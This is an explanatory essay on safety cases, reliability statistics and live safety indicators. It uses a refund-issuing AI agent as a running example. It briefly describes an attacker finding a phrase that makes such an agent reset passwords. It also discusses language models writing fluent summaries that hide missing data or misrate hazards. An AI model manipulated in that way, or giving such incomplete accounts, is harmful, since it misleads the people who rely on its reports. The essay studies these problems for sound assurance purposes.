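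Failures may also come in clusters. Suppose a fault in the customer database affects 1,000 consecutive tasks. The company then has about 300 independent observations instead of 300,000, and under the rule of three, up to 1% of the batches could fail. That is up to 3,000 bad tasks in an average month. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption of independence by treating the probability of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown.

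Adversaries are harder to handle because they don't choose tasks at random. Once a fraudster finds a phrase that gets the agent to reset a password, the failure rate depends on how often the fraudster uses it, so last month's rate doesn't predict next month's. The fraudster will also prefer methods that raise no alert, which lowers *c*. Engineers can specify the worst attack the system must withstand and test whether it does, instead of estimating a frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an attack a design basis threat, by analogy with the largest credible tsunami that a nuclear plant has to survive.

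### How much operating experience can support

Some failures would be so harmful that even a tiny rate is too high, and no feasible period of failure-free operation can show that the rate is low enough. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An assessor with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for some number of hours without failure can give it only a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failure. To support a median time to failure of a billion hours, the assessor would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 114,000 years.

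The refund company would have the same trouble supporting a claim of one failure in a billion tasks. It would need a perfect log and three billion tasks without a failure, which would take 833 years at 300,000 tasks a month. Continued testing also finds fewer and fewer faults. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

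Later work has softened this conclusion only for more modest targets. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a level low enough for systems such as aircraft electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognizes that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

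Evidence from other sources, such as a simple and well-tested safeguard, can reduce the operating experience needed. Assessors usually include this evidence through a Bayesian prior, but when failures are rare, the choice of prior can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. The assessor states only what the evidence can justify, for example "90% confident that the system meets its design target". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favorable conclusion.

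*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. An ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to claim, with 95% confidence, that a car is as safe as US human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Neither can use the miles without a death to claim that the car is better than its design target, because nothing in their stated prior beliefs supports that claim.

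The method also shows how doubt about a software update increases the number of miles the new version must drive. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the old version needed because the old version started with strong evidence that it met its target, while the new one has only a weaker claim to be at least as good.

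A conservative assessment can still be too optimistic if the log has too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or missing a danger. The monitor fails once after a long clean run has given an assessor 95% confidence in it. If the log records only that it failed, a further clean run restores that confidence. If the log also records the kind of failure, an assessor with the same prior beliefs may never regain it. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor almost never fails in that way, which would make the failure strong evidence of a bad one. The less detailed log therefore leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor assumes the worst in both cases.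 A further clean run can restore confidence if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, but that requires separate evidence about each kind.

### Accepting a risk

Suppose the register's estimate of 6.5 unauthorized refunds per 100,000 tasks is correct. At $180 each, that is about $3,500 a month. The calculation doesn't show whether that loss is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat how much risk people should tolerate as a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They observe that people accept deaths on the road more readily than deaths in the air or on the railways, and that, by one judgment, the tolerable risk from self-driving cars is a hundredth of that from human drivers.

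They also separate how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A manager may accept 20 bad refunds a month on good evidence but reject "probably fewer than 20" if no one knows how likely the log is to record a bad refund.

Accepting a risk takes a named person with the authority to refuse it, a threshold and a reason. An updated statement for R-07 might read:

> The head of payments accepts the risk of unauthorized refunds until 31 March 2027, because having staff approve every refund would cost more than the money lost to unauthorized ones. This acceptance lapses if the upper end of the estimated range passes 40 a month, if the agent's model changes, or if the nightly test of the refund block fails.

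A generator can check all three conditions every night and notify the head of payments when one of them has ended the acceptance. It cannot supply the reason for accepting the risk, because telemetry doesn't record what the company is willing to lose or what else it could do with the money. It also shouldn't choose the threshold, because a generator that set it a little above each month's estimate would never report a breach, however bad the refunds became. If the generator renewed the acceptance automatically on 31 March, the register would credit the head of payments with a decision that nobody had made.

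Teuscher makes a similar point about the cloud pilot. Live evidence makes the assessment more accurate, but the government agencies using a service still have to decide whether they can accept its risks. The refund company may need someone more senior than the head of payments to accept the risk of account takeovers, because customers would bear most of the harm while the company would keep the savings from leaving password resets to the agent.

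## Safety cases that update with live data

The head of payments used November's figures to accept one risk. The company uses a safety case to make the larger decision of whether the agent should issue refunds on its own at all. The safety case combines those figures with test results and explains why they are enough. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reported that companies still updated their safety cases by hand, which was expensive and led to errors, even though researchers had proposed several ways to automate part of the work. Newer designs connect individual claims to telemetry, so engineers can see within hours or days that a claim no longer holds.

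### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with one claim about the system and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them directly. The argument explains why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on without proving them. A fuller version of the refund agent's safety case might look like this:

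Claim 1 of the safety case is that the agent can safely issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. A refund can do harm if it is too large, if it repeats an earlier one, or if the customer lied to get it, and Claims 2 to 4 deal with these cases. Claim 2 is that the agent cannot pay more than $200 on its own, and the evidence is the payment-system test of 2 December. Claim 3 is that, on average, no more than one repeat refund a month gets past the block, and the evidence is the same test and the payment system's list of refunds. Claim 4 is that losses from customers' false stories stay within the level that the head of payments accepted, and the evidence is residual-risk statement R-07. The argument assumes that the agent cannot change the payment system's settings (Assumption A) and that a refund cannot do serious harm in any other way (Assumption B).

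Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the notation's elements. A claim is a "goal", the reasoning that splits it into smaller claims is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Other boxes hold the context, the assumptions and the justification for particular steps.

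Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes a published AI safety case for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The refund company could make the same mistake with Claim 2. The 2 December test shows that the payment system rejected the large refunds that testers tried, but someone still has to explain why it would reject all other large refunds, perhaps because every refund passes through the same check.

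A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, which would defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. A defeater for Claim 3 might be that the agent could compensate a customer twice by adding store credit to a refund, and the block doesn't check for this.

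Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for recording each defeater, including who raised it, which version of the system it concerns, why someone dismissed it and what should reopen it. They based the card on 46 papers and tried it in two case studies, but have not yet tested it with users. Recording the reason for a dismissal seems especially useful. If engineers dismissed the store-credit defeater because the agent couldn't issue store credit, they need to find that note when somebody adds the feature.

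### What happens when an indicator crosses its threshold

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in a safety case. The definition comes from work on UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. Koopman, who led the standard's development, explains it in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). How smoothly a car corners matters to passengers, but it is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

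For Claim 3, the company could count the repeat refunds that the payment system pays without approval each month, and set the threshold at three. This would distinguish a working block from a failed one quite well. If the block works and lets through an average of one a month, the chance of four or more in a month is about 2%. If it has failed and lets through an average of ten a month, the chance of three or fewer is about 1%. Both figures assume that repeats occur independently.

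Suppose a software release on 1 January changes the format of order numbers, and the block stops recognizing orders that customers have reopened. Repeat refunds rise to ten a month. At that rate the fourth occurs after 12 days on average, so the indicator crosses its threshold around 13 January.

Claim 3 has lost its support, and so has Claim 1, because the argument for Claim 1 depends on all three smaller claims. The agent may still be safe enough, but the company no longer has a good reason to think so. Claim 4 should be reviewed, since the head of payments accepted R-07 on the understanding that the block worked. Although the indicator is unrelated to the $200 limit, Claim 2 also has a problem, because the evidence for that limit came from a test of the old release.

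The payments team should get the alert first, because it can repair the block. The head of payments has to reconsider R-07. The manager who allowed the agent to issue refunds has to decide whether the agent may continue issuing them, and could require human approval for reopened orders in the meantime. After the repair, engineers need to repeat the December test on the new release, recalculate the residual risk and correct the safety case. A generator can send the alerts and list the affected claims, provided someone has recorded how the claims depend on one another.

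*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes similar responses for self-driving cars. An operator might reduce the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road. A larger fleet leaves less time to respond because the same fault causes harm sooner.

In this example, the nightly test with a dummy order should have detected the problem on 2 January, but it passed every night because nobody had ever reopened the dummy order. The test is a leading indicator, meant to give warning before harm occurs, while the monthly count is a lagging indicator of refunds the company has already paid. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves by recording every case in which a high-level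 indicator crosses its threshold while the lower-level ones that should have given warning stay normal. The January failure is such a case and should lead someone to add a reopened order to the nightly test.

Staying below a threshold supports a claim much less than crossing it counts against the claim, because the metric can miss relevant events. For example, the count would miss repeat refunds paid as store credit. A crossing also needs interpretation when the claim concerns an average. Koopman describes a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometers. A single incident may be within that rate, so engineers have to look at the history of the whole fleet.

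### Live safety cases for vehicles

UL 4600 requires developers to include indicators in the safety case, collect violations and use them to improve the product. They must also consider whether a software update calls for different indicators. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) reports that safety cases have become a best practice for autonomous vehicles since the standard appeared in 2020. But UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Two companies could both follow it and choose very different thresholds.

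Wagner and Cârlan work for Edge Case Research, which makes a tool called nLoop. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) explains that the tool connects a safety case to databases, issue trackers and testing tools. When new data arrives, nLoop recalculates the indicators, then the status of the claims attached to them, then the status of the whole case. Developers use the result to decide what to change, and tests of the changed system supply new data.

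Serious crashes are too rare to be a good measure of small changes in safety. Carlson (2024), in *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems*, a talk from the same company, proposes estimating their probability from more frequent failures. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures lead to an accident. If failures A and B must both happen, their probabilities multiply. If either is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B)). Carlson proposes replacing single probabilities with distributions from simulation and road data, then checking whether the two sources agree.

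Both formulas assume that failures are independent. Carlson acknowledges that the tree may omit unknown conditions, and that no one has established how large the gap between simulated and real data can get before it becomes unsafe. Both accounts of the company's methods come from its own staff, and neither gives the number of crashes the methods have prevented.

### Practical drift

Denney and Pai work at NASA's Ames Research Center on what they call dynamic assurance, which means maintaining justified confidence that a system's risk still matches the approved level. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), they connect indicators to both the claims in a safety case and a model of how accidents happen. A violated indicator then shows which claim has a problem and roughly how much the risk has changed.

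One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway's centerline, using a neural network to estimate its position from sensor images. If the runway markings are hidden, the aircraft may stray and eventually run off the side. The safeguards include emergency braking and switching off the network's estimates when they become unreliable.

Suppose the switch-off worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. After the aircraft enters service, operators let the network run for longer before switching it off, because this gets aircraft off the runway sooner. By the original standard, the safeguard then fails in four of ten taxi operations. Adding the six successes to the earlier tests gives an updated estimate of

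(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

Denney and Pai also revise the estimate of how often markings are hidden, and put both figures into the accident model. The estimated chance of running off the runway rises by 49%, from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations, but the rating on a conventional risk matrix stays "low". If operators also delay the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. Even at that rate, there is a 79% chance that 1,000 taxi operations would pass without an aircraft leaving the runway.

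Practical drift occurs when people relax safeguards a little at a time to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the system ends up running at a higher risk than anyone approved. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the rules. Denney and Pai compare it to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit, which isn't always unsafe but is riskier in general.

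The refund company could drift in the same way. Managers might let the payment system approve second refunds under $20 automatically to save customers a wait, and later raise the limit to $50. Customers would be happier and no large loss would appear, but the argument for Claim 3 would still describe a block that no longer applied to small refunds. If somebody also stopped counting the automatic approvals as repeats, the indicator would stay below its threshold. Denney and Pai therefore insist that engineers keep the original definition of a failure even after operators change how a safeguard works.

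Their numbers are illustrative, and the method needs care with so few observations. They set the indicator's threshold at two failures in ten operations. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time, as in the flight tests, would fail more than twice in ten operations about 47% of the time. They also count every operation without a recorded failure as a success, including any in which the markings were visible and the aircraft never needed the safeguard. A nightly attempt at a second refund avoids this problem because each attempt tests the block.

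Denney and Pai have built part of the method into AdvoCATE, their safety-case software. The prototype takes in live data from simulations or sensors and colors each indicator green or red. It passes only average estimates through the accident model, so it shows the residual risk without a range of uncertainty.

### Machine-readable safety cases for AI

Researchers have started applying these methods to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues argued that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases, but that more research was needed on when and how to update them after release. One proposed answer is the Dynamic Safety Case Management System. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) builds on that proposal with reusable templates, including one for systems that developers repeatedly update and redeploy.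 It uses these templates in a continuous evaluation process that links claims to live metrics.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) goes further and builds the case out of machine-readable assertions. Each assertion names a property, the method used to measure it, the result and the conditions under which it holds. It also includes a description for human readers, a link to the evidence and a hash of the tested component. Rules then calculate new assertions when developers change or combine components. Some assertions depend on others, so a good test score counts only if the logs show that training finished properly.

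Zhao works through the example of a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The first 8,000 documents are 95% accurate. Developers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate, and the software calculates a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This figure is the accuracy of the collection. If most customers ask about topics in the new documents, the accuracy of the material they rely on will be closer to 80%. The calculation is correct, but using it to support a claim about answers would also require an argument about what customers ask.

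After release, an automated checker samples 1,000 answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy is to send an alert when errors reach 3% and to restore the previous version of the chatbot when they exceed 4%. Zhao attributes the rise to users who have started asking about topics that the documents don't cover well. The checker detected a real change, but if Zhao is right, restoring the older version probably won't fix the problem, because that version would struggle with the same questions.

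Zhao recognizes that some judgments can't be reduced to a metric, and suggests that a policy could also require a signed review from an expert. This would stop the software from approving a release by itself, though it would be up to the company to give the expert enough time to read the evidence.

### Formal verification and runtime checks

Testing covers only some of what a program can do. Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a model of the software satisfies a requirement in every situation the model allows. In the method Yan and colleagues developed, engineers write a requirement in restricted English, and software translates it into a formal statement and runs a suitable verification tool. The result becomes evidence for the matching claim in the safety case. When the design changes, the checks can run again. The team applied the method to a robot that removes screws,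 a mail-delivery robot, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle and a high-voltage controller.

A proof of this kind applies to a model of the system. The refund company might prove that its payment system never pays a second refund on the same order without approval, as long as each order keeps one recognizable number. The January release broke that condition, so the proof would have remained valid while the real system paid people twice.

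*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which engineers attach a runtime monitor to a claim that depends on an assumption about sensors or control software. If the assumption fails, the software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the relevant log. It can also reopen a claim when a confidence score falls below a set level, such as 0.95. Each claim includes an estimate of the effort needed to gather new evidence, so that engineers can rerun easy checks automatically and spend their own time on the difficult ones.

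So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment, and the runtime monitors are still a proposal. They demonstrated the finished part on the design of a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store, slows down above one radiation level and stops above a higher one. Their software rewrites part of the safety case whenever results from one of the two verification tools change, but engineers link results from the other tool by hand.

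### Hazards that nobody listed

Assumption B in the refund case is that a refund cannot do serious harm in any way the case doesn't cover. A single event can disprove this. Suppose the agent's confirmation email includes the customer's new address, and a former partner who still has access to the inbox uses it to find the customer. The case's indicators would all stay normal, because they count repeat refunds, large refunds and financial losses.

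The company cannot show that Assumption B is true, however much data it collects, because checking a list of hazards for completeness would require a complete list to compare it with. The rule of three doesn't help, because it covers only events that the log would record.

The better designs show this gap but do not close it. Yan and colleagues reproduce a standard example of Goal Structuring Notation in which "All hazards have been identified" appears as an assumption, with no evidence supporting it. Ratiu and colleagues list 11 challenges to the use of indicators, the first being that there may be no sufficient set of them for a complex system in an open world. Gohar and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring frameworks need engineers to specify in advance what should trigger an update.

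Some hazards are missing from a safety case because its writers chose a narrow scope. Feakins and colleagues discuss one framework that covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that size. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the AI developer Anthropic's first Risk Report, proposes that future reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered" that gives a reason for each exclusion. Readers could then challenge the scope, but the section could only list risks that somebody has already identified.

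People have to keep looking outside the case to find the rest. The refund company can collect reports from staff and customers, read about other companies' incidents, and invite outsiders to attack the agent. It can also count the incidents that match none of its claims. Several in one month would be strong evidence that the list is incomplete. A year without any would be mildly reassuring if people were still looking.

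### The dispute over AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the safety case without the process that made it useful. In their view, too much of the work on AI safety cases starts with a finished model and gathers evidence that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers run tests too, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. A comparable safety case for AI would cover choices about training data and model design, then testing, and then monitoring until the developer retires the model. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this process, AI safety cases could become the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave criticized after the Nimrod crash.

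Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects on different grounds in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, arguing that asking researchers to write a case for safety encourages them to think like advocates. He expects companies to want the case to make them look good, and to release the model even if they can't write a convincing one. He would rather they publish a risk report with the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents and employee interviews, and have independent experts review it.

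Greenblatt also gives the best reply to his own proposal, which is that evidence about powerful AI will probably be sparse and companies can avoid looking for more. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if companies have to prove safety, but it looks like permission to continue if critics have to prove danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers. But he doubts that a weak safety case would make anyone stop a company, and he expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones.

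Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the version that AI developers have adopted. This answers only part of his objection, because a company could collect evidence from the first day of training and still publish the most flattering selection. Indicators with thresholds fixed before release would make that harder, since a crossed threshold is difficult to explain away. The company would still choose the indicators, though, and could ignore a crossed threshold if nobody had the power to stop the release.

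Bowen and colleagues wrote that under British defense standards, evaluations need only confirm one compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues are more convincing in their reply to this claim. They cite the defense ministry's own guidance on managing equipment throughout its life, and note that engineers keep reassessing military systems until those systems leave service.

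Experience with a real model offers some support for safety cases. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman says his team had earlier written detailed cases for hypothetical future models. Working on an actual deployment forced them to establish exactly what security and evidence they had, which he says usefully changed their focus. The team members are not neutral judges of their own work, but the benefit he describes is specific, and it came from working through the argument themselves.

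The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Greenblatt thinks developers should perhaps include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticize it. A safety case that recorded its defeaters, with the evidence for each, would contain much of what he wants from a risk report. The two sides still disagree about who controls the document and whether anyone can stop a release when the argument fails.

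### Whether safety cases improve safety

Industries have used safety cases for decades, but there is very little evidence about whether they prevent accidents. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research showing that money spent on safety cases does more good than the same money spent on other safety work, and found almost none. The main earlier review relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. The three researchers judged reports of successful projects to be little more than detailed anecdotes. All three work at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases originated, and Habli also co-wrote the paper that urges AI developers to adopt the full method.

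The lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. Companies rarely publish them, accidents are rare, and it is hard to find two similar projects where only one used a safety case. Most other safety activities have the same problem. Habli and colleagues still take some criticisms seriously, including the risk that people building an argument for safety will overlook evidence against it.

They also reject testing whether safety cases have any effect. Writing one takes money and engineers' time, often from other safety work, so it almost certainly changes something, possibly for the worse. They would rather compare rival explanations of how safety cases affect what engineers do. One explanation might be that writing the argument exposes gaps in people's knowledge, and another that the finished document discourages further questions. Live updates could strengthen either effect. Engineers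 may return to an argument they had stopped thinking about when an indicator crosses its threshold, but if every indicator is green, they may decide they don't need to read it.

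## Safety documents written by language models

After the refund block failed in January, the company had to describe the incident, explain why Claim 3 no longer held, and rewrite the instructions for staff who approve refunds. A language model could summarize the logs, draft the new argument and instructions, or review a version that somebody else had written.

These tasks differ in how easily people can check the results. A manager can compare a summary with the log it came from. A draft argument is harder to check, because no log shows whether it covers the right hazards. When a model reviews a document and finds nothing wrong, the document may be sound, or the model may have missed a problem.

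The US aviation regulator's AI roadmap suggests that software could also generate certification documents. Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA researchers, quote this passage in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They wanted to know whether any science supported the "buzz". Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly answer that question.

### Fixed rules and fluent prose

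Suppose the payment system's data feed had stopped on 20 November. A script that counts repeat refunds and prints "pass" at three or fewer would treat the last ten days of the month as having no repeat refunds. This is a bad mistake, but the script would make it whenever the feed stopped, and an engineer who reads the code can fix it for all later reports.

A language model given the same incomplete data might write, "The refund block performed reliably throughout November." A reader could not tell from that sentence that any data was missing. On another run, the model might mention the gap. Engineers can make the output repeatable by fixing the model's random choices, but still no line of code shows when the model will mention missing data.

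Random variation can also mislead the people who test these tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool built on language models. In an early trial, stronger written instructions seemed to make the tool cover every item on a list of safety principles. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the trial with fixed settings.

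The refund company could have a script calculate every figure and verdict, and have the model write only the text around them. That text could still mislead. For example, given a count of two and the verdict "pass", a model may add that the block is "highly effective", which neither the count nor the verdict supports.

### Drafting hazard analyses and safety cases

Carmakers assess hazards before they design a vehicle's safeguards. Under ISO 26262, the industry's main safety standard, engineers rate how often drivers encounter a situation, how serious the injuries could be, and how easily the driver could avoid an accident. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a risk class, which determines how strict the safety requirements are.

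*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 of these analyses, written by certified engineers, from industrial projects. All concern unintended drive force, as when a car speeds up by itself. The researchers tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the scenarios, and gave the models three solved examples each time.

With these examples, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for explaining how the accident would unfold. Another model scored each answer by comparing it with the engineers' own, and its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. The models often left out circumstances that affect the danger, such as a bend or poor visibility. In one case, the engineers described a car going downhill toward a vehicle 33 meters ahead, while the model put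 the car on a straight road and omitted the distance. However, the scenario printed by Wu and colleagues doesn't mention a slope, so the low scores may partly reflect facts that the models weren't given.

The models were also poor at choosing the risk class. The best scored 0.261 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A simple rule based on road type, speeds and a few similar facts scored 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and instructions. Disagreement among experts explains little of the models' poor performance, because the two engineers who checked each reference answer agreed about 90% of the time.

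Asking the models to reason step by step made the most dangerous kind of error more common. The share of hazards they wrongly rated as needing no special safety class rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For the most serious class in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A reviewer who saw a page of reasoning above each rating might well trust the rating more. Other errors overstated the risk. When a pedestrian crossed 33 meters ahead of a car that was already slowing down, one model assumed the driver could hardly avoid a collision and chose a class two levels too high.

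This experiment covers only one malfunction, and newer models may do better. It suggests that the refund company could use a model to list the ways a refund can go wrong, but shouldn't let it choose the ratings in R-07.

Experts are an imperfect standard of comparison. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in the commands and interactions between parts of a system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports a test of a language model on 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the STPA handbook. For a radiation therapy machine, the model found every link the handbook's experts had marked, along with many they hadn't. Some of the apparent false alarms in the test were real links that the experts had missed.

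*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. It found that models quickly suggest possible hazards and safeguards, many of them useful, but also produce generic or duplicate entries and miss rare hazards. Missing rare hazards is the most serious fault, because staff are also likely to overlook them. Many of the papers used public examples, which the models may have seen in training.

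A language model that writes a complete safety case can also connect its parts incorrectly. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) compares cases written by GPT-4o, an older model, with cases written by people. (An assurance case has the same form as a safety case but can also cover other properties, such as security.) GPT-4o recovered 75% to 90% of the claims, evidence and other elements, but was less reliable at connecting them. If a model put the test of the $200 limit under the claim about repeat refunds, Claim 3 would have no support even though every element was present.

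### Finding defeaters and reviewing safety cases

Models can also look for reasons to doubt a safety case. This seems a safer use, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. But someone has to decide which suggestions are bad, and experts often disagree.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analyzed 171 defeaters that a model had generated for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where, and why. On the "why" scores for the cruise control, they agreed about 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave mostly 2s, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

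kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

(0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

The experts' highest kappa on any part of either case was 0.442, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the defeaters whose scores the experts agreed on, which scored an average of 0.84 out of 1. The classifier is more consistent than two people, but it can't learn from the agreed cases whether a disputed defeater matters.

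A long list of defeaters can make a weak safety case look strong. Gohar and colleagues warn of superficial, "confidence-inflating" defeaters. If a model raises 100 weak doubts and engineers dismiss them all in an afternoon, the case will appear to have survived tough scrutiny.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models produce 960 reviews of four complete, published assurance cases, including one for a pump that gives patients painkillers. The models' average ratings were similar, but their agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, with kappas between −0.16 and 0.15.

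The reviews contained useful findings. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged as unsupported the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash did too, but it also wrongly flagged a claim about underdoses, apparently because it confused two claims that had the same label. All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims or referred to parts of a case that didn't exist. Stronger models have since replaced all four, and one of the researchers rated all the reviews, so the results are a poor guide to how often today's models make these mistakes.

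### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including some meant to relieve shingles and genital herpes. Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected its factory from 28 to 30 October 2025. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April, describes what they found.

The owner told the investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had created drug specifications, procedures, and master production records, which set out how to make each batch. The FDA found that the company had failed to review these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the rules, and cited this failure as a separate violation.

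The investigators also found that Purolea had sold drugs without gathering evidence that its manufacturing process reliably produced what it should, a step called process validation. The owner replied that she hadn't known about this requirement because, in the words of the FDA's letter to her, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

Much of the letter concerns older kinds of failure. An investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened directly onto the production area. Purolea released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. It didn't adequately test its ingredients and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality staff didn't ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also considered the shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs.

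Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter, though some of its products were still on the market. If it resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorized member of its quality staff must review and clear anything an AI agent produces.

None of these AI-written documents came from telemetry. A master production record describes how workers should make a drug and contains no measurements of what they did. The case therefore does not show how accurately models summarize logs or how often they omit legal requirements. The FDA did not accuse Purolea of fabricating compliance reports, which critics have accused the compliance company Delve of doing. It also did not claim that AI caused the dirt or the missing tests.

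The case shows that readers cannot find a missing requirement in a document unless they already know it should be there. An expert would have looked for process validation and noticed that it was absent. The owner had no reason to look for it, from the agent's documents or otherwise, but she was still responsible.

Eglovitch (2026) interviewed Kalie Richardson, an attorney, for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. Richardson doesn't think the FDA objects to AI drafting. She thinks the problem was that nobody at the company knew enough to recognize the AI's mistakes. She also called the documents "completely inaccurate", but the FDA's letter doesn't identify a specific false statement in them. The investigators learned about the insects by visiting the factory, and the insects could easily have remained there even if the paperwork had been better.

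### Links and "no evidence" fields

One remedy is to link every sentence to a log entry or other source so that a reader can check it. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had a model write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire-monitoring system under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The model searched the manufacturer's documents and cited what it found. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the cases, 307 (86%) had a link to a source. The researchers usefully treat the other 49 as signs of possible gaps in the documentation. They note that the 86% measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct.

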